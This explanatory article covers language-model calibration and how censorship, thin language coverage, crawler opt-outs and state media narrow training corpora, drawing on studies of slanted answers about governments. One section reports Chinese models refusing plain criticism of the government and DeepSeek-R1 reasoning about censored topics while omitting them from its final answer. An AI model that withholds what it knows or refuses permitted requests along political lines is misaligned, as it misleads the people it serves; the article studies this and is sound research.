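# Keeping a Language Model Calibrated When Its Training Data Are Censored, Thin or One-Sided

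## What does it mean for a model to be calibrated, and how can a corpus mislead it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time by estimating what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models. A developer trains the model on a corpus, a body of text that includes web pages, books, news archives and forum posts. The model's estimates come from this corpus, as does most of what it can state about history or medicine without looking it up.

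Several pressures limit the text available for training. Governments forbid or delete writing on some subjects, and people who fear punishment never write it. Some languages have far less text online than others, so an event discussed mainly in Tigrinya may leave few traces. Platforms and publishers restrict which text may stay up and who may copy it. A narrowed information environment is one in which such pressures leave facts or views missing from the available text, or outnumbered in it, for reasons unrelated to their truth. How strongly each pressure affects real corpora has to be measured.

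A model trained on narrowed text could still be safe to consult if it were less confident where it was more likely to be wrong. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates calibration with a test for rain forecasts that the statistician Philip Dawid described in 1982. A forecaster passes if it rained on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and if the same match holds for every other probability the forecaster used.

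### How text becomes probabilities

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next at each point in the corpus. The training procedure computes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the token that did come next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce that penalty.

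Suppose the words "the restaurant opened in" appear in 100 passages, followed by 1890 in 70 of them and 1923 in the other 30. If the model gives 1890 a probability of 0.5 and 1923 the rest, its average penalty is 0.69. Raising the probability of 1890 to 0.9 increases the penalty to 0.76, while 0.7 gives the lowest possible penalty, 0.61. Pretraining therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the text. The penalty does not depend on the year the restaurant actually opened, so a model can match its corpus and still be wrong about the world.

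Calibration is a by-product of this process. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that is right on only 60% of the questions on which it is 70% confident. Lowering the probability of its favoured answers to those questions would reduce the penalty, and pretraining should find such an easy improvement. Kalai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with calculus. They multiply the probability of every string whose probability is above a certain threshold by a factor *s*, then rescale so that the total is one. The model's miscalibration at that threshold equals the absolute value of the slope of the average penalty at *s* = 1. If the slope is not zero, some other value of *s* would reduce the penalty, so training has not reached a minimum.

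The experiments mostly support this. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia, factual and mathematical questions. For each question they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all models with no training beyond pretraining were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. On the mathematical questions, they were no longer well calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering.

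The argument requires the penalty to be near its minimum on each set of test questions separately, a condition that matters for censored or thinly covered subjects. Nakkiran and colleagues consider the condition plausible if the set resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining text. That is probably true of popular trivia, but probably not of questions on a subject that censors have kept out of the corpus.

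Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet much of an assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on sample answers, then use reinforcement learning to make it more likely to produce the kinds of answer that human raters or automatic checks score highly. Post-training determines the model's manner and which requests it declines, but it also tends to worsen calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

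It is less clear which training step harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The version trained only on sample answers stayed fairly close to the base model, while the version also trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers was badly miscalibrated. But this comparison covers only one model, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes the miscalibration to instruction tuning itself (training on sample answers to instructions) and to synthetic data.

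Scoring practices also encourage overconfidence. Most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero.

### Measuring the match

To score calibration, an evaluator needs the model's confidence in each answer and a judgment of whether the answer was right. That judgment usually comes from an answer key. When the available text on a topic is censored, thin or one-sided, the key may also be unreliable, because whoever compiles it may be drawing on the same text.

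*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three measures of a model's confidence: its internal probabilities, the percentage it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on another. Users see only the text, so a well-calibrated internal probability is of little use to them if the text sounds certain whatever that probability is.

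The commonest measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It gives 60 of them at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, so its accuracy is 75% and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 26 right, so its accuracy is 65% and the gap is 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

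The Brier score is calculated for each answer as (confidence − outcome)² and then averaged, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Suppose a model answers ten questions with 80% confidence each and gets eight right. Its Brier score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16, and its ECE is exactly zero. A second model also gets eight right, but it has 95% confidence in those eight answers and 20% in the two wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.01 and its ECE is 0.08. The first model has the better ECE, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers and so can't be used to tell them apart.

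As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, a model can push its ECE towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. The Brier score does not reward this, because it is lowest only when the probabilities match the true frequencies. A model that is well calibrated by either measure can still make errors. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that a well-calibrated model will be wrong 30% of the time when it is 70% confident.

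### What an average can hide

The ECE formula takes the absolute value of each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy, so errors in different bins cannot cancel, but overconfidence on some questions can still cancel underconfidence on others in the same bin. A model that is calibrated on a set of questions as a whole can therefore still be badly calibrated on a subset of them.

Imagine 1,000 questions, all of which a model answers at 80% confidence. Of these, 900 concern well-covered topics and 100 concern narrowed ones.

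| | Questions | Confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-covered topics | 900 | 0.80 | 765 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Narrowed topics | 100 | 0.80 | 35 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| All questions | 1,000 | 0.80 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The pooled accuracy is exactly 0.80 and the pooled ECE is zero. The model gets 45 more answers right than its confidence implies on the well-covered topics and 45 fewer on the narrowed ones, so the two errors cancel. Someone who asks only about the narrowed topics will get answers with 80% confidence, about two-thirds of which are wrong.

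The Brier score is a slightly better warning. A model that stated 0.85 on the first group and 0.35 on the second would score about 0.14 instead of 0.16. But an evaluator who sees only the 0.16 cannot detect the problem, since a model with 80% accuracy on every topic would get the same score. Adjusting the confidence afterwards does not help either if the adjustment uses only the confidence. Every answer here has the same confidence of 0.80, so the adjustment would change them all equally.

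The numbers in the table are invented, but the pattern occurs in real models. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) searched for it in 12 base models on four benchmarks, without a preset list of topics. They trained a small network to place questions near each other when the model's confidence erred in the same direction, then checked the resulting groups on fresh questions. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, calibration error in the worst group exceeded the overall figure by at least 0.06. On average, those worst groups held 41% of the test questions. In several model families, calibration was more uneven in larger models. These results don't show that narrowed text is the cause. The benchmarks cover medical questions, general exams and people's preferences between chatbot replies, and the method locates badly calibrated regions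 without explaining them.

If an evaluator knows the topics, they can report the calibration error for each one and highlight the worst. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) does this on four datasets and finds that calibration can sometimes be improved without topic labels. Corrections based on features of the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, reduced both the average error and the worst topic's error more than a single correction applied to all questions. However, a model whose corpus contained only one account of an event may not express any doubt for this method to detect.

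Developers rarely publish even the pooled figure. Hu and colleagues reviewed the reports for major model releases after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and found no calibration metrics in any of them.

### Absent, outnumbered and suppressed facts

When a model fails on a narrowed topic, the cause may be what the corpus lacks, what it repeats, or how post-training changed the model.

Some facts, such as the birthday of a neighbour who has never appeared in print, are absent from the corpus. Patterns in other people's birthdays do not help, and for every right date there are 364 wrong ones. The honest response is to spread the probability over the whole year or to say that the date is unknown. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

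Other facts are in the corpus but outnumbered by false versions. Suppose the restaurant's licence, scanned by a local archive, gives 1923, while the owner's website, the menus and every travel guide repeat 1890. A model that reproduces the proportions of the text will favour the false date, with high confidence. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested something close to the idea that training favours true statements anyway because they fit together better than false ones. The test used small models trained on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, against the 50% that copying frequencies would produce. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the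 correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8% across model sizes, and the shortfall below 50% came from differences in length. The correct solution did have a slight advantage over one false rule of another design, so the result is not universal. These are toy corpora in which the two sides appeared equally often. But if truth has no clear advantage over a consistent falsehood at equal numbers, a model seems unlikely to favour it when it is outnumbered forty to one.

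Facts tend to be absent from a corpus when coverage is thin, meaning there is little text on the topic, whatever its slant. One-sided coverage comes mostly from one party or view, so even when there is plenty of text, some facts tend to be outnumbered by that side's claims.

Suppressed facts are different because the model learned them, but post-training taught it not to state them. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found signs of this in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave it 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had censored articles. For 12 topics, it returned an error or nothing. For another 72, about 11%, the reasoning dealt with the topic but the final answer contained none of its keywords. Neither happened on 20 comparison topics. Counting keywords is a blunt method, but it shows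 that the model had material that did not reach the reader. Some of the blocking may also come from a filter on the company's servers, which no change to the corpus would affect.

Refusals can follow political lines quite closely. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that the Chinese ones were much more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They also refused some plain criticism of the government, even though they could distinguish criticism from calls to organise.

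It is often hard to tell from the outside which condition is affecting a model. Pan and Xu, in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and gave inaccurate answers. A refusal suggests post-training or a filter, but an inaccurate answer could come from either of those or from a corpus in which the accurate account was rare. American models can show a similar problem. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

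Suppression also distorts the measurement of calibration when an evaluator scores only the questions a model answers. If the model in the table refused all 100 questions on narrowed topics, the remaining 900 would show 80% confidence and 85% accuracy, and the model would appear slightly underconfident.

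## How do censorship, language gaps and platform rules narrow a training corpus?

Most large training corpora begin with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has been copying web pages since 2008. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) report in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that filtered versions of Common Crawl supplied over 80% of the training text of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama. Companies disclose little about the training data of their newer models, so researchers usually study public corpora built from the same archive, such as FineWeb, which holds over 15 trillion tokens of English, and FineWeb-2, which covers other languages.

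A fact or view reaches a training corpus built from web pages only if someone writes it down, the page stays online, a crawler (a program that downloads pages automatically) copies it, and the developer's filters keep it. Together, these steps make up the selection mechanism.

### Governments remove text and add it

Censorship keeps facts out of the corpus, but governments can also flood it with their own text, for example through news agencies that publish for free in many languages. Inconvenient facts may then remain in the corpus but be outnumbered by official claims.

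Blocking a website can prevent text from being written as well as read. China's government blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia intermittently from its founding in 2001, and completely from May 2015. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) cite evidence that an earlier block, in 2005, also reduced contributions from people outside mainland China. These editors could still reach the site, but they had lost much of their audience.

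Baidu Baike, a domestic substitute for Chinese Wikipedia, grew to 16 million entries by 2019, about 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia had. Its editors must register under their real names, and reviewers check each edit before it appears. Entries on political leaders and the military may cite only government outlets. Baidu Baike had no entry for the "June 4th Incident" (the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989), and when Yang and Roberts tried to create one on the protest movement, the site returned an error. Developers of Chinese language software were still drawn to Baidu Baike as training data, probably because of its size.

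Yang and Roberts tested how this choice affects word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. For each political term, they took its average similarity to a set of positive words, subtracted its average similarity to a set of negative ones, and compared the results from the two encyclopedias. With positive words such as "stability" and negative words such as "chaos", the Baidu embeddings were less favourable to freedom (by 0.62 standard deviations), democracy (0.50) and collective action (0.66), and more favourable to the Communist Party (1.05). When they used a general dictionary of positive and negative terms instead, the difference for democracy remained but the one for freedom disappeared.

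Dissidents scored slightly better in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia with the general dictionary, the opposite of what Yang and Roberts had expected. They suspect that Baidu Baike contained too little text about these people for the embeddings to form clear associations. Two-thirds of the 18 figures they examined had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia, although Wikipedia is much smaller. If their explanation is right, censorship had made coverage of some subjects one-sided and coverage of others thin, and a search for hostile language would have missed the thin coverage.

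They also used the embeddings to train programs that classify news headlines as positive or negative. The best program was right 82.8% of the time with Baidu embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia embeddings. But the Baidu versions leaned towards negative labels for headlines about freedom and collective action, and towards positive ones for figures the Party admires. These leanings were not visible in the overall accuracy, and pooled calibration scores have the same limitation. The study cannot isolate the effect of censorship, because the encyclopedias also differ in who writes for them, and censorship influences who becomes an editor.

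A government's allies can also rewrite an existing source. In June 2023 a former director of Wikimedia Russia launched Ruwiki, a copy of Russian Wikipedia edited to comply with Russian law. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compared 1.9 million Ruwiki articles with the originals. Ruwiki's editors had changed only 1.75% of them, and about half of those changes did not touch the text. But the changed articles accounted for 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views. About 44% of the changes concerned the status of territories, sanctions, and the vocabulary used for Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Ruwiki's founder has announced plans to train language models on it. A developer who compared a random sample of articles with the originals would find nearly all of them identical and might conclude that the source was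 safe.

### State media in the FineWeb corpora

To measure how much text governments add to a corpus, researchers need a list of the outlets that publish it. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) started from State Media Monitor, a database of state and public media worldwide. They had a language model suggest a web address for each outlet's channels and newspapers, then checked the suggestions by hand, which gave them 1,183 addresses. They extracted every page in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 that matched one of these addresses and dropped countries and languages with very few pages. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. Many are repeat copies from successive crawls, leaving about 58 million distinct pages.

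State Media Monitor assesses each outlet's funding, ownership and editorial independence, then assigns it one of seven levels of control. Li and colleagues merged the three most controlled levels into "controlled" and the other four into "independent". The BBC counts as independent, while China's Xinhua and Russia's RT count as controlled. Al Jazeera also counts as controlled, so the label is a poor guide to accuracy. It describes government control of an outlet, and Li and colleagues did not judge whether particular articles are true.

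Among the English state media pages, the controlled share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in mid-2025, mostly in two bursts. In the autumn of 2016 it went from 36% in one crawl to 60% in the next, as the number of controlled pages more than doubled and the number of independent ones held steady. Governments may have been publishing more, or the crawler may have visited a different set of sites. The second burst began in early 2024, when the share rose to 81% from about 70% in the last crawl of 2023, and it was above 90% by the spring of 2025. This time independent pages fell several-fold while controlled pages changed much less, and Li and colleagues attribute the shift to independent outlets opting out of web crawls.

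The controlled outlets' share reached 93% mainly because independent state outlets nearly vanished, not because propaganda grew sharply. State media of all kinds fell from 0.36% of English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying these figures by the shares above shows that controlled outlets rose modestly, from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%.

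Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, although government control of outlets changes over time. Under the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises, from 33% to 82%, but the figure of 93% depends on using the 2025 labels. One important change is that State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, from independent to controlled in 2025. The agency's pages from earlier years therefore count as controlled too, and they account for about 9 million of the 79 million English articles.

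The audit also leaves out private media, which dominate the news in countries such as the United States, and it detects state media only on the outlets' own sites. State-coordinated media (news text that a government scripts or curates) can also appear elsewhere. Hannah Waight and colleagues found Chinese text of this kind in CulturaX, another multilingual corpus.

### Crawler opt-outs, paywalls and licences

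A website can use a plain text file called robots.txt to name crawlers and list the parts of the site they should not visit. The convention dates from the mid-1990s, and crawlers can ignore it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. In August 2023 OpenAI announced that site owners could use the file to turn away its crawler, GPTBot, and many soon did.

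In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined 14,000 of the web domains behind three public corpora to measure the early effect. They counted a domain as restricted if it barred at least one major AI developer or web archive from the whole site. Restricted domains supplied about 1% of the corpora's tokens in mid-2023 and 5–7% by April 2024. The share reached 20–33% among the largest sources, and rose from 3% to nearly 45% in a year among large news sites. Forums and social media platforms also added restrictions quickly. Many sites forbid crawling in their terms of service, and by that measure 45% of C4, one of the three corpora, was off limits. Most crawlers ignore these terms, so the terms matter more in legal disputes than for what a corpus contains.

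Opt-outs make training corpora more one-sided as well as smaller, because reliable news sites block AI crawlers more often than unreliable ones. In September 2025 Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites and found that 10.6% blocked GPTBot completely. Among 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, 55% of those rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, against 8% of those rated mixed and 4% of those rated low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with 9% of misinformation sites.

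These two studies agree partly because both took their ratings of outlets from Media Bias/Fact Check. Popularity may also explain some of the gap, as about a quarter of the thousand most visited sites block GPTBot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also classified about 15,000 domains without using those ratings, by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared them on Twitter. Of the domains that both groups shared fairly evenly, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7% of those with a strongly partisan audience on either side. In 2022, both kinds of domain had blocked Common Crawl's crawler at nearly the same low rate.

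It is harder to show that the opt-outs have changed what models learn from. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the share of tokens from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate a relative increase of 12% to 55% in text from partisan domains, depending on the period and the group, but they do not claim that opt-outs caused it. They also found no decline in the educational quality of FineWeb's text. The share that passed an automatic quality test rose slightly, from 8.3% to 9.7%.

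Opt-outs also do little about pages that a crawler has already copied. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined sites in CommonPool, a collection of images and text drawn from Common Crawl, and found that about 353,000 robots.txt files now mention Common Crawl's crawler. The owners probably objected after the archive had their pages. In FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb selected for educational quality, over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 come from domains that have since closed those pages to Common Crawl. A developer who keeps the old copies will therefore have good coverage of events up to about 2023 and much thinner coverage of later ones, with most of the loss among careful news outlets.

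Paywalls keep out any crawler that does not log in, even if the site's robots.txt file allows crawling. State media are usually free to read, so crawlers can collect them more easily than newspapers that depend on subscriptions. A developer can get past both paywalls and robots.txt restrictions by buying a licence. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several other papers admitted OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others. A company with such agreements may have a much more balanced corpus than FineWeb, but outsiders cannot audit it. Findings about public corpora therefore probably apply best to developers who depend on those corpora.

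Some sites refuse training but allow retrieval, in which a system fetches a page when a user asks a question. A model may therefore be able to look up articles that its developer could not train it on. Only 6.5% of the top million sites blocked the crawler that ChatGPT uses for retrieval. The internet company Cloudflare has since proposed an extra line for robots.txt that lets owners state separate preferences for search, use in AI answers, and training (*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, 2026).

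### How web text divides among languages

In August 2026, W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put English at 49.5% of websites, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. English has a smaller share of individual pages. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that 40.6% of pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl were in English, 1.3% in Turkish, 0.7% in Persian and 0.65% in Arabic. The two counts differ because W3Techs counts each site once, however many pages it has. Neither measures the amount of text, and both depend on software to recognise the language. Common Crawl's detector recognises 160 languages, so its figures do not correctly count pages in any other language.

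The remaining text is also concentrated in a few languages. According to *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, Russian and Chinese each supply about 13% of the documents in FineWeb-2, and those two plus German, Spanish, Japanese and French supply about 60%. Italian has nearly four times as many documents as Standard Arabic, although Arabic has several times as many speakers. Some of the imbalance comes from how the text is collected. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data have always been biased towards English, and has begun projects to widen its coverage.

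A small percentage can still be a lot of text. FineWeb-2 has about 59 million pages in Persian, and *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* argues against describing such a language as simply lacking digital text. Uyghur, by contrast, has only 166,000 pages. When a language has so little text, a few outlets can supply much of it, as the WorldStateMedia audit shows.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | Share from state media | Part of that share labelled controlled |
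|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8% | 0% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The Uyghur share is only about 30,000 pages, which would be a negligible fraction of the Russian text. For Uyghur, Turkmen and Belarusian, nearly all the state media pages outside the controlled group come from unlabeled outlets, so the controlled share could be larger than the table shows. In Hausa and Māori, the state media are almost entirely independent broadcasters. Their articles may well be accurate, but a model that learns Māori from this corpus gets a noticeable part of its text from very few newsrooms.

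The audit measures text that states add through their own outlets, but it cannot detect posts that censors deleted or that people decided not to write. Its low figures for Russian and Chinese therefore do not mean that these corpora are free of government influence. In Chinese, the missing posts may matter more than the added text.

### What developers filter out

Raw web pages contain a great deal of spam and duplication, so developers discard most of them, and the rules they use are another part of the selection mechanism. For 20 languages with plentiful text, including Russian, Arabic and Persian, Apertus's developers kept only the 10% or 33% of documents that scored highest for quality. They sampled at random for all other languages in FineWeb-2. To build FineWeb-Edu, developers had a language model grade half a million passages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a smaller program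 to imitate the grades, and kept passages that scored at least 3. Such a filter can unintentionally favour one kind of writer. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite earlier work that found that filtering C4 removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities.

Filters may have less effect on political balance. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify documents sampled from open training sets. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in the pretraining corpora. These corpora came from different developers, yet their documents expressed similar positions on eight policy issues, which suggests that the choice of filter changed little. The ratios were higher in two post-training sets for one model, OLMo 3, at 4.5 and 6.3 to one,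 although under 3% of the documents in either set were political. None of these ratios alone shows that a corpus has been narrowed, because nobody knows what the ratio would be if everyone had written freely and developers had kept everything.

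## Does a narrowed corpus change what models say?

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses six linked studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries, to test whether state media in a training corpus affect a model's answers. They might have little effect, because they are a small share of the text and post-training reshapes the answers afterwards. Most of the studies measure favourability, or how well an answer reflects on a government. An answer can be favourable and true, so the results are evidence of slant but not necessarily of error.

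### Scripted news in the corpus

The Publicity Department of China's Communist Party sends scripts to newspapers, which print them as ordinary news. Waight and colleagues started with 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to such scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. In the first study, they looked for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. They compared five-word sequences and counted a page as a match if it overlapped with an article so much that human readers generally suspected that one had copied the other or that both had copied a common source.

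About 3.1 million of the 189 million pages matched, or 1.64%. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword, while pages about football or the weather stayed near the overall rate. A source that makes up a very small part of a corpus can therefore supply almost a quarter of the text on one subject.

Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so the WorldStateMedia audit, which searched by web address, would miss most of the rest. When Waight and colleagues ran the same kind of search with a similar amount of text from Chinese Wikipedia, they found about a twelfth as many matches.

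A page can match an article without repeating it, because Chinese officials use many set phrases that may appear in both. Like the WorldStateMedia audit, the count also leaves out whatever censors removed.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their corpora, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases distinctive of the state-coordinated articles and gave five commercial models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

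The official phrases do not seem to be easier to guess than ordinary ones. In a sample of the corpus, only 6% of the official openings had a single possible continuation, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones. The official phrases were probably in the models' training data. The test does not measure how much state-coordinated text the data contained, or whether it affected the models' answers.

### Adding the news to a model

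The third study is the only one that changes the corpus and observes the result. Waight and colleagues started with Llama 2 13b, a Meta model with very little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They made three versions:

- one trained on scripted news;
- one trained on unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
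- one trained on general Chinese web text from CulturaX, with pages resembling state-coordinated media removed.

All three then received the same post-training, almost entirely in English. Waight and colleagues asked each version 144 questions about China, in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the answer of a Llama 2 model without the extra Chinese text. A result of 50% would mean no difference.

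After 6,400 scripted articles, a tenth of the total, the model already gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two corpora also pushed answers in the government's favour, but less strongly. So some of the shift comes from Chinese text in general, and some is specific to scripted news. The percentage measures how often an answer was more favourable, but not by how much.

The change in individual answers could be large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on general web text both answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news called the system a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country. The models did not follow this order on every question. When asked whether local elections are fair, the model trained on general web text answered yes and described a multi-party system, while the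 one trained on unscripted news mentioned that candidates need government approval.

The scripted articles were in simplified Chinese, the written form used in mainland China, but they also changed answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and weaker in Korean, which matches how many tokens each shares with simplified Chinese. The articles had some effect in English too.

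This experiment is the best evidence that a corpus can cause slant, but it differs from commercial training in ways that probably exaggerate the effect. The model was trained on the scripted news last, and models tend to retain recent text better. In commercial training, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. The effect also shrank when Waight and colleagues translated the post-training examples into Chinese, and commercial developers do post-train in many languages. The result did hold in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment added official text and removed nothing, so it tests the effect of one-sided coverage but not of deleting text.

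### The same question in two languages

If commercial models learned from state-coordinated media in Chinese, they should describe China's government more favourably when prompted in Chinese. Waight and colleagues began their fourth study by asking GPT-3.5 questions such as whether a leader is a dictator or whether an institution is a "rubber stamp". They asked each question in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer came from which prompt, chose the more favourable one. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

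The team then used language models as judges to cover more questions and models. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and in 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The larger model had the larger gap in both families. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

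Questions written by researchers may not resemble what people ask, so the fifth study used 822 real chatbot prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, plus 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The gap persisted in every model. In the study's sample of real Chinese conversations about politics, half were requests for text, such as school essays or work documents, so slant in the answers could reach readers who never used a chatbot.

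The gap between languages is not enough to establish its cause, because people who write in Chinese may view China more warmly than people who write in English even without the Publicity Department's influence. The third study partly addresses this by finding that scripted news had more effect than other Chinese text, but that result comes from a small model.

### Thirty-seven other countries

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their official language's speakers, so that the country's own press probably supplies much of the text about its politics. They put about 134 questions per country to four models, in the official language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

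In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the freest countries, they were about as favourable as the English answers or slightly less so. The trend did not appear when the team used the same languages to ask about China or the United States, which suggests that the cause is not simply that answers are more polite in some languages.

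This result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways. Some of their languages, such as Turkmen, also have little text online, so a model's answers about Turkmenistan could reflect thin coverage, one-sided coverage or both. Institutions other than state media might influence models' answers in a similar way. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health authorities do.

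Most of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024. On a companion website, Waight and colleagues repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with the models available when the paper came out. Every model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89. The newer models also completed state-coordinated phrases much more often than the older ones.

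Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is decisive, but argue that media control best explains the results of all six. The main limitations they give are that their collection captures only part of what the state scripts and almost none of the state's indirect influence on other writers, and that they cannot observe a commercial model that never trained on text shaped by state media control. The researchers also found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026).

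### Could post-training explain the pattern?

Post-training might produce the same gap between languages even with a balanced corpus. The people who write and rate sample answers in Chinese may judge China's government differently from those who work in English. Developers may also work harder on political answers in English, so the gap could come from a shift in the English answers rather than the Chinese ones.

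Post-training cannot explain the results of the Llama experiment, because it was identical for all three versions. Only the companies that make commercial models could run such a test on them. The pattern across 37 countries is harder to explain by post-training, unless the raters in each country had absorbed the views of their own press. In that case, media control would still be the cause, but it would act through the raters instead of the corpus.

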